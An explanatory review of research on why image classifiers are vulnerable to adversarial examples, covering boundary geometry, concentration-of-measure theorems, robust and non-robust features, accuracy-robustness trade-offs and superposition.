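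Those ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because a flat boundary with a random orientation would give similar ones. For such a boundary, the √(d/m) rule predicts that an attacker confined to 128 of 3,072 dimensions needs a change 4.9 times as long. The measured ratio was somewhat higher than this on CIFAR-10, but lower than predicted on ImageNet (5.7 against 6.5) and on handwritten digits (3.6 against 7). The autoencoder also only roughly approximated the sheet. Its CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals, more than 20 times the length of a typical adversarial change.

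The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objected that no study had proved that adversarial examples lie off the sheet. *When adversarial examples are excusable* answers this for synthetic images. The researchers controlled the process that generated these images, so they knew the sheet exactly, which nobody does for photographs. The adversarial examples did lie off the sheet, and confining the search to it made the attack over 90% less effective.

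Melamed and colleagues proved that a network can be weak off the sheet without training having pulled the boundary towards it. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights, so it never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to the data. That part keeps its random starting values. As a result, the gradient perpendicular to the data is, with high probability, at least as long as

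√(½ × share of units that are active × share of dimensions perpendicular to the data).

If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are perpendicular to the data, this is about 0.5. A small perpendicular change also provably flips the answer, but only if the network has few hidden units compared with the number of perpendicular dimensions. If 98 directions held all the variation in CIFAR-10, the condition would allow about eight hidden units. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the leftover part and makes the network more robust.

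*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) also stresses that these perpendicular gradients barely change during training. The proof may therefore explain how the weakness that Daniely and Mehalel found in random networks survives training. It is also a reason to doubt that clinging is the main cause in high dimensions, where Shamir and colleagues found that the boundary was already close to the images when training began.

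The two pictures also differ on what adversarial training does. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that the training removes the tilt, whereas Shamir and colleagues think it deepens the dents. Both pictures predict that adversarial changes will then follow the sheet more closely, so observing this would not show which is right. The pictures may also be compatible, since Shamir and colleagues say that a dented boundary looks tilted up close between two data points. They leave open why attacks transfer between models.

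### How much of input space belongs to a class?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the whole region that a network assigns to a class, not just the boundary near the data. It defines this region as all possible images that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. To sample the region, the authors start from uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stop as soon as it passes 0.9.

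They measure the dimension of the samples mainly with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. It equals 1 if all the variance is in one direction and 3,072 if it is spread equally over 3,072 directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060. For real photographs of a single class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. The ratio differs from the region's actual dimension, which is always 3,072 because an image with a probability of 0.91 can change slightly in any direction and stay above 0.9.

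Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must pass close to every image. To illustrate this, they place an ellipsoid with d dimensions at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance to it from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of its radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all of them.

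A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget, so the model does not account for the smallest adversarial changes. Size matters as well as dimension. By the same formula, a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions has an expected squared distance of about 468, nearly as large as that of an ellipsoid with few dimensions.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust, and their class regions were further from random noise. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these included deer, dogs and horses, from regions with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

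This correlation does not show that a lower dimension makes a network robust, because adversarial training could affect both and the researchers did not vary the dimension on its own. Another problem is that the fixed threshold of 0.9 selects a more extreme set of images in a robust network. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant would change the selected set without moving the decision boundary, so the measured dimension could change while robust accuracy stayed the same.

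The sampling method also affects the estimate. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly that of the ordinary network. In the least robust networks, the class region is so close to random noise that the search barely changes the starting image, so the samples keep the spread of the noise. In robust networks, the search has to change the image more, so the gradient can move the samples further in shared directions, which lowers the ratio. Part of the link between dimension and distance may therefore come from the sampling method.

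The short distances alone show that almost any noise image is close to every class in a fragile network. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed for the "truck" class that distances measured from photographs follow the same pattern across networks. But they estimated the dimension only from samples that began as noise. Repeating the estimate from other starting points would show how much of the estimated dimension of 3,060 is due to the network rather than to starting from noise.

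## Does high input dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several theorems from 2018 suggest that the networks described so far are fragile partly because of the inputs they classify, not only because of how people design and train them. If inputs have enough dimensions and are spread out evenly enough, any classifier that meets certain mild conditions has adversarial examples, however it is trained. These theorems rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial size.

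A sphere is the simplest example. If one direction is called "up", a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n-dimensional space typically lies about 1/√n above or below the equator, by the same reasoning as for random noise and the decision boundary. In three dimensions that is more than half the radius, but in 3,072 dimensions it is 0.018, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. The choice of "up" was arbitrary, so the same holds for every equator.

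Suppose a classifier gives one label to the northern half of a sphere and another to the southern half. On a globe, a step of 0.1 from the southern half reaches only another 5% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the same step leaves less than one part in 7 million of the surface out of reach. Changing the shape of the boundary while keeping the two regions equal in size does not reduce this reach, because a classical theorem shows that, of all sets covering half a sphere, the half sphere grows the least when expanded by a fixed distance.

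### Two spheres, one inside the other

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task to test this idea. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found misclassified points an average of only 0.18 away from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

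They proved that for any model, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Three very different networks all came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as the geometry allowed.

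The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. They used a simple network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which suits the task, and it learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. When they trained the same network on only one million points, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but it still had adversarial examples.

Real data also allow a greater distance between inputs and errors than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was far more fragile than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere argument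 probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Any classifier that makes some errors

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. Under its definition, an attack succeeds only if the model's answer is wrong for the changed input itself, so the model must already have a region of errors.

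Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set holding at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), an attacker with budget b can reach an error from more than half of all inputs. Suppose instead that the attacker could reach an error from at most half. The inputs out of reach would then make up at least half, so at most a share α(b) of all inputs would lie further than b from them. Since the error rate is greater than α(b), some error would lie within b of an input that is out of reach, which is a contradiction. With a total budget of b + b₂, the attacker can reach an error from all but at most a share α(b₂) of inputs.

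If an input has n independent parts and the attacker may change any of them freely, the number of changes needed to fool a classifier grows only with √n. For a classifier with a 1% error rate on inputs of 3,072 independent numbers, changing 169 of the numbers (5.5%) is enough to fool it on 99% of inputs. With 100 times as many numbers, changing 0.55% is enough. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so these figures do not apply to images.

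Independence is a more natural assumption for training examples, and Mahloujifar and colleagues used the same inequality to prove a result about targeted poisoning. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm trains on 50,000 independent examples and gets a certain test input wrong for 1% of possible training sets. An attacker who can replace about 680 examples, or 1.4%, can cause that error for 99% of training sets without using any false labels. The proof assumes that the attacker sees the whole training set first, and it does not show how hard it is to find the right replacements.

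### Any classifier on the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that applies even to a perfect classifier. It covers images made up of n numbers between 0 and 1, which are points in a cube with sides of length 1. For a random image from a given class and an ℓ2 budget of ε, the probability that the classifier either gets the image wrong or has an adversarial example within the budget is at least

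1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The class has a probability density on the cube, and U is the density's largest value. A class that fills the cube evenly has U = 1, and one that fills a hundredth of it evenly has U = 100.
- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube, including points that look like noise.
- The points that receive this class's label take up at most half of the cube.
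- Any change of label counts as an adversarial example, even if a person would also relabel the changed image.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the published formula and extends the theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong answer. If that answer's region fills a thousandth of the cube, reaching it takes at most about 1.5 units of extra distance in any dimension.

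For an evenly spread class, a budget of 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but a change of length 1 is smaller relative to the cube when there are more of them. The diagonal of an n-dimensional cube has length √n, so in 3,072 dimensions the change is about 1/55 of the diagonal. Spread evenly, it alters each number by about 0.018.

A slight restriction on the images can remove the guarantee. At a budget of 1, the formula gives a negative number once U is greater than 145, so the theorem provides no information. In 3,072 dimensions, a box with sides of 0.998 has only 0.2% of the cube's volume. A class that stays inside it therefore has a U of at least 470, even though its images can be almost as spread out as in the full cube.

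The conclusion also depends on how distance is measured. The formula is the same for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and for an evenly spread class it reaches 99% at a budget of about 0.95. In ℓ2 that is a faint change to the image, but in ℓ∞ it lets the attacker turn nearly black pixels nearly white. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number.

Some classifiers on the cube do withstand small ℓ∞ changes, so this is not just a weakness of the proof. One example checks only whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. If the images fill the cube evenly, only 6% of them lie within 8/255 of the decision boundary, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change the answer on every image. Another theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers attackers who may change a few pixel values by any amount. For an evenly spread class, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough to get 99% of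 images misclassified.

### How concentrated are photographs?

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, measured concentration in real image collections. They looked for the set that holds about 5% of CIFAR-10, roughly the error rate of a good classifier, and grows least when expanded by the attacker's budget. They searched among half-spaces (all the points on one side of a flat boundary). On artificial data where the correct answer was known to be 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%.

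At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best set Prescott and colleagues found grew from 5.2% to only 6.3% of the test images. A classifier that made all its errors in that expanded set would have a robust accuracy of nearly 94%, compared with about 75% for the best model in Bunzel's compilation. The best set found in an earlier search, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), grew to 18%, which still left a large gap between the limit and the best models. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason existing image classifiers are vulnerable.

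Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that this method ignores the labels, so relabelling every image at random would not change the limit. For data in two bell-shaped clusters, they proved that the slowest-growing error set lies on the far side of one cluster, where the inputs are easiest to classify and no sensible classifier would make its errors.

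They therefore required the error set to contain ambiguous images, which they identified from the labels that several people had given each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's ambiguity score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most common other label. The resulting limits were much lower than the earlier ones, so 94% is a poor guide to what training could achieve. Images that confuse people probably account for part of the gap.

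### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved a necessary condition and a separate sufficient condition.

A classifier can be robust on nearly all images only if at least one class has a localised distribution, meaning that nearly all its mass lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. An image is safe from an attacker with budget ε only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, very little of a region is that deep, so nearly all the images of some class must fit into a tiny volume. For example, removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 leaves a share 0.9ⁿ of its volume, which in 3,072 dimensions is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

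Localisation does not guarantee robustness. Suppose two classes each fill half of a box with sides of 0.5. The box has a volume of only 0.5ⁿ, so both classes are localised. But the box is a smaller cube, so the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues can be rescaled to fit it. The rescaled theorem shows that any classifier can be made to misclassify more than 99.99% of the images in at least one class by moving each image a distance of at most 1.

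The sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class must have a region that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier can then assign each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, with adjustments where these areas overlap, and it fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of images under attack.

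In an example from Pal and colleagues, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole of a sphere and is denser towards the pole, while the other covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary between them still correctly classifies 90% of the first class after a change of 0.01 and, in high dimensions, practically all of the second. The first class's density has no upper limit, so the inevitability bound does not apply. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists for such data, but gives no general method for finding one.

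### The same pictures at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested these ideas on three image datasets. VegSeed contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 covers 30 kinds of dish, and ResynthDB contains AI-generated images that the classifier must trace to one of ten generators. The researchers shrank large originals to several sizes to vary the input dimension without changing the subject matter.

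To measure localisation, they enclosed each class in a box aligned with the main directions in which its images varied, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The average for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The values for the other two datasets also rose.

With these values, the bound on the cube is useless. At 32×32 pixels, a λ of 0.80 makes U at least exp(3,072 × 0.80), or about 10¹⁰⁶⁷. For a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ per number, the lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is then −10¹⁰⁶⁶, which any probability exceeds. The bound becomes positive only if an attacker changes each number by about 0.5, half its full range.

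The measured localisation is probably too high. VegSeed has only 300 original images per class, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made the 30,000 they needed by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them. A box around a limited sample tends to be smaller than one around the whole class. The classes also share much of the shrinkage, since λ for the whole of VegSeed was 2.31 at 96×96 pixels. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, which reduces the volume without necessarily moving the classes apart. The researchers did not measure separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

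They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three datasets. For each network, they searched for the smallest change that would fool it on each image, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of images. As resolution rose from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, this figure fell about sixfold for the most robust networks on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases.

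Whether the attack is "easier" depends on the measure. The ℓ2 length of a change is √(n × mean squared change), where n is the input dimension. Between these resolutions, n grows from 12,288 to 480,000, so the mean squared change has to fall by a factor of 39 to keep the length constant. The table compares the two measures. CLIP+MLP is a pretrained image encoder, CLIP, with a small trained classifier on top.

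| Network and dataset | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MLP without defence, VegSeed | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Most robust network, VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Most robust network, Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ → 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| Most robust network, ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ → 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 → 1.2 |
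| ResNet-50 without defence, ResynthDB | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ → 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 → 0.16 |

In the first four rows, the change becomes smaller per pixel but larger in total ℓ2 length, so the high-resolution networks would be harder to fool with a fixed ℓ2 budget. The same is true of every combination of architecture and defence on Food-30. Attacks became easier by both measures only for some networks on ResynthDB, where the classifier may have to rely on weaker cues. The per-pixel measure, mean squared change, is arguably closer to what a person sees, because enlarging an image together with its perturbation increases the ℓ2 length but leaves the mean squared change the same.

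The network's input dimension cannot explain the tenfold fall for CLIP+MLP. This model resizes every image to 224×224 pixels, so the network always receives 150,528 numbers. One possible explanation is that an attacker who edits a 64×64 image can make only coarse changes to the enlarged version, while a larger original allows finer ones.

### Counting pixels or counting patterns

An image's ambient dimension is the number of values it contains. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways its images vary, which is usually far smaller. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, obtained estimates between 10 and 20 for a single class of CIFAR-10 photographs.

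Shafahi and colleagues separated ambient from intrinsic dimension by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of b×b identical pixels, which multiplies the ambient dimension by b² and leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at an ℓ2 budget of ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable at bε, and vice versa. The ℓ2 norm of each image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinary networks were nevertheless much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling, so the extra vulnerability came from training.

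Input gradients are a possible explanation. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that the Lipschitz constant of untrained networks with random weights becomes large in high dimensions. This constant is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input.

A single unit that adds up its weighted inputs shows how this can happen. If the unit has n inputs, random weights of about 1/√n keep its score at a similar size whatever n is. But the absolute values of the weights add up to about 0.8√n, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 1.4 with 3,072 inputs and by 9.7 with 150,528. A fixed ℓ2 budget can shift the score by the same amount in both cases, because the weight vector always has a length of about 1. On the enlarged digits, a network could avoid the problem by dividing each original weight equally among the pixels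 of its block, but ordinary training won't necessarily find that solution.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input dimensions, with digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels, which have 3,136. Although the dimensions are nearly equal, the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more dimensions and so lowers U.

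The comparison does not isolate intrinsic dimension, because the two datasets also differ in how well separated their classes are. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness and found this problem to be common. The papers generally associate high dimension with lower robustness and wide separation with higher robustness, but most examine only one property at a time. Reducing the dimension leaves fewer features to tell the classes apart, so it can also reduce their separation.

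## Does the weakness lie in the features that models learn?

Two datasets with the same dimension and spread can contain very different patterns for a network to learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with the ones people recognise, and an attacker can exploit them.

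In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. If the labels y are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every input, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

An input made up of two independent numbers shows why training for accuracy can favour a non-robust feature. Suppose the first number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. The most accurate linear classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker can change each number by 0.2,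 this classifier's accuracy drops to about 8%, while the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the first number drops from 84% to 79%.

The weight of 40 tilts the decision boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary, as Tanay and Griffin describe. They suspected that overfitting caused the tilt in deep networks, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new data.

### Two experiments with altered training sets

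Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They paired each training image with another one chosen at random, then used a gradient search to alter the random image until it produced almost the same activations as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the original's label. Patterns that this network doesn't use should stay as they were in the random image, where they are unrelated to the new label. They then trained a new network on the altered images without any attacks.

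The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks on the original test images, in percent. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training (Ilyas and colleagues) | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
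| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network partly robust, though at a budget of 0.5 it had less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gave. The filtered images also carry information from an adversarially trained network. The result held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights.

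The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged, so the new labels looked wrong. When the new classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images, where guessing would give 10%.

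In a harder version, each class received the label of the next one, so every altered dog image was labelled "frog". A network that learned only what people can see would call dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect", the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones.

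If different networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data, an attack on one should work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical commentary, reports that even initially sceptical researchers replicated and largely extended the findings.

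The attack might also add small traces of features that people recognise in the new class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that these leaked features could account for a small amount of accuracy in the random-label version. They are less likely to explain the shifted-label result, because the original, visible features there all point to the wrong class.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised the possibility that the new network was just copying the old one through its answers, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network must be copying features, as they had claimed, rather than weights.

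*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Each step of its attack pushed a target CIFAR-10 network towards the wrong class and ten others, trained from different random starting weights, towards the right one. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network on only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

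Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of attack. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of the original test images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferring ones classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog.

He also built a task in which the data have no fragile patterns by any reasonable geometric definition. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But changes of just 0.01 flipped a neural network's answer on almost every test image after it had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

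Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other models and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features.

Nakkiran noted that the shifted-label experiment also applies to poisoning, since an attacker who can slightly alter every training image can make the trained network shift its answers while leaving all the labels correct. Because the experiment is symmetric, changes of ℓ2 length 0.5 to the training images would make a CIFAR-10 network give the shifted label on 43.7% of ordinary test images.

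### Are the features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help with learning without labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the filtering procedure and trained networks on them in several ways. One method trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and a third to remove added noise. They then used a simple linear classifier to test what each network had learned.

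With the robust images, every method kept at least 79% of the accuracy it had with the original photographs, but with the non-robust images, the worst method kept only 31%. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Non-robust images from that collection gave 65% of the usual accuracy when the network learned from labels, but only 14% when it learned by removing noise. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

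Their result does not refute the original one, because Ilyas and colleagues counted any feature that predicts the label on new photographs as useful, even if it is a shortcut. The test also favours robust features, because the researchers extracted both kinds from networks trained with labels, and networks trained without labels may not respond to some of the same patterns.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Ilyas and colleagues had used ℓ2 budgets for both the filter and the test. Running gradient search for up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy they measured by no more than two points. The filtered data may therefore protect only against the kind of change that the filter network was trained on.

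### Must a robust model be less accurate?

If accurate networks rely on non-robust features, they should lose accuracy when they stop using those features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which this loss is unavoidable. Each input has one reliable number, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label.

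With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak number is right only 51% of the time. But the average of the weak numbers has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak number by 0.06 reverses the sign of their means, and the sign of the average is then almost always wrong. The reliable number would have to move by more than 1 to change sign.

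No classifier can escape the conflict. Suppose the reliable number is +1 and the weak numbers average −0.03. An input like this occurs naturally when the label is −1 and the reliable number is wrong, which is true of 5% of inputs with that label. An attacker can also produce it from the 95% of +1 inputs whose reliable number is right. The classifier has to treat both cases alike. To be 99% accurate, it can answer +1 in at most a fifth of the natural cases, so it is right in at most a fifth of the attacked ones, or 19% of all inputs. In general, if the reliable number is right with probability p,

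robust accuracy ≤ (1 − accuracy) × p / (1 − p).

An accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable number gets 95% on both.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. The odds partly support this objection. At a typical altered input, the reliable number favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the weak numbers together favour the opposite label by about 66 million to 1, so anyone who knew how the data were generated would change the label too. People still see the same object in a photograph after an attack, so the theorem may describe a different situation.

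Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real classes lie close enough together to force such a conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the smallest distances, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

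| Dataset (Yang and colleagues) | Usual budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the budget, so an attacker cannot turn two such images into the same picture. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart. It gives each input the label of the closest class, and by the same reasoning as for nearest neighbours, no change smaller than r can alter its answer. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the budget.

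The theorem assumes we know the distance to every possible image of each class. With only a training set, the rule becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which the table does not show to be accurate. A new photograph of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest dog and even further from the nearest cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a similar point with a family of artificial tasks. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, but learning a robust one may take more data.

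Yang and colleagues therefore blame training methods for the loss of accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary network. Under attack, it was right on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images, so its robustness had failed to generalise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% for one variant of adversarial training, without lowering ordinary accuracy. It gave no such gain with standard adversarial training.

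Later progress largely supports them. The most robust model in Bunzel's compilation has 93.6% accuracy on ordinary inputs, which almost matches their ordinary network from 2020. It is still about six points behind today's best ordinary classifier, and nobody has shown whether that gap is unavoidable.

However, data with separated classes can still have non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that a model might rely on brittle patterns even when a perfect robust classifier exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

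### More features than dimensions

A network might also be fragile because of how it stores features, even if each feature is robust on its own. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps cause little interference when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one input.

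An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features into a large error. If 100 features share 20 dimensions, the cosines between their directions must be about 0.2 in size on average. Suppose every pair overlaps by 0.2. One active feature then raises or lowers the network's reading of another by 0.2, which is small enough that the network can learn to ignore it. But if the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, in whichever direction helps, the reading shifts by 0.99, almost as much as if the feature itself were fully active. The combined change has a length of only 0.5, and a change of that length to the feature itself would shift the reading by just 0.5.

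Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that the vulnerability of toy networks trained to compress and reconstruct a list of features rose more than threefold as superposition set in. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work to networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by varying how often features were active in the training data, and attacked the reconstruction with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when features settled into opposite pairs.

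They also tested the reverse direction. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the ordinary toy network they examined had about twice as much interference as its robust counterpart. The robust networks were often harder to fool than their level of superposition would predict, so vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition, probably including how it is arranged.

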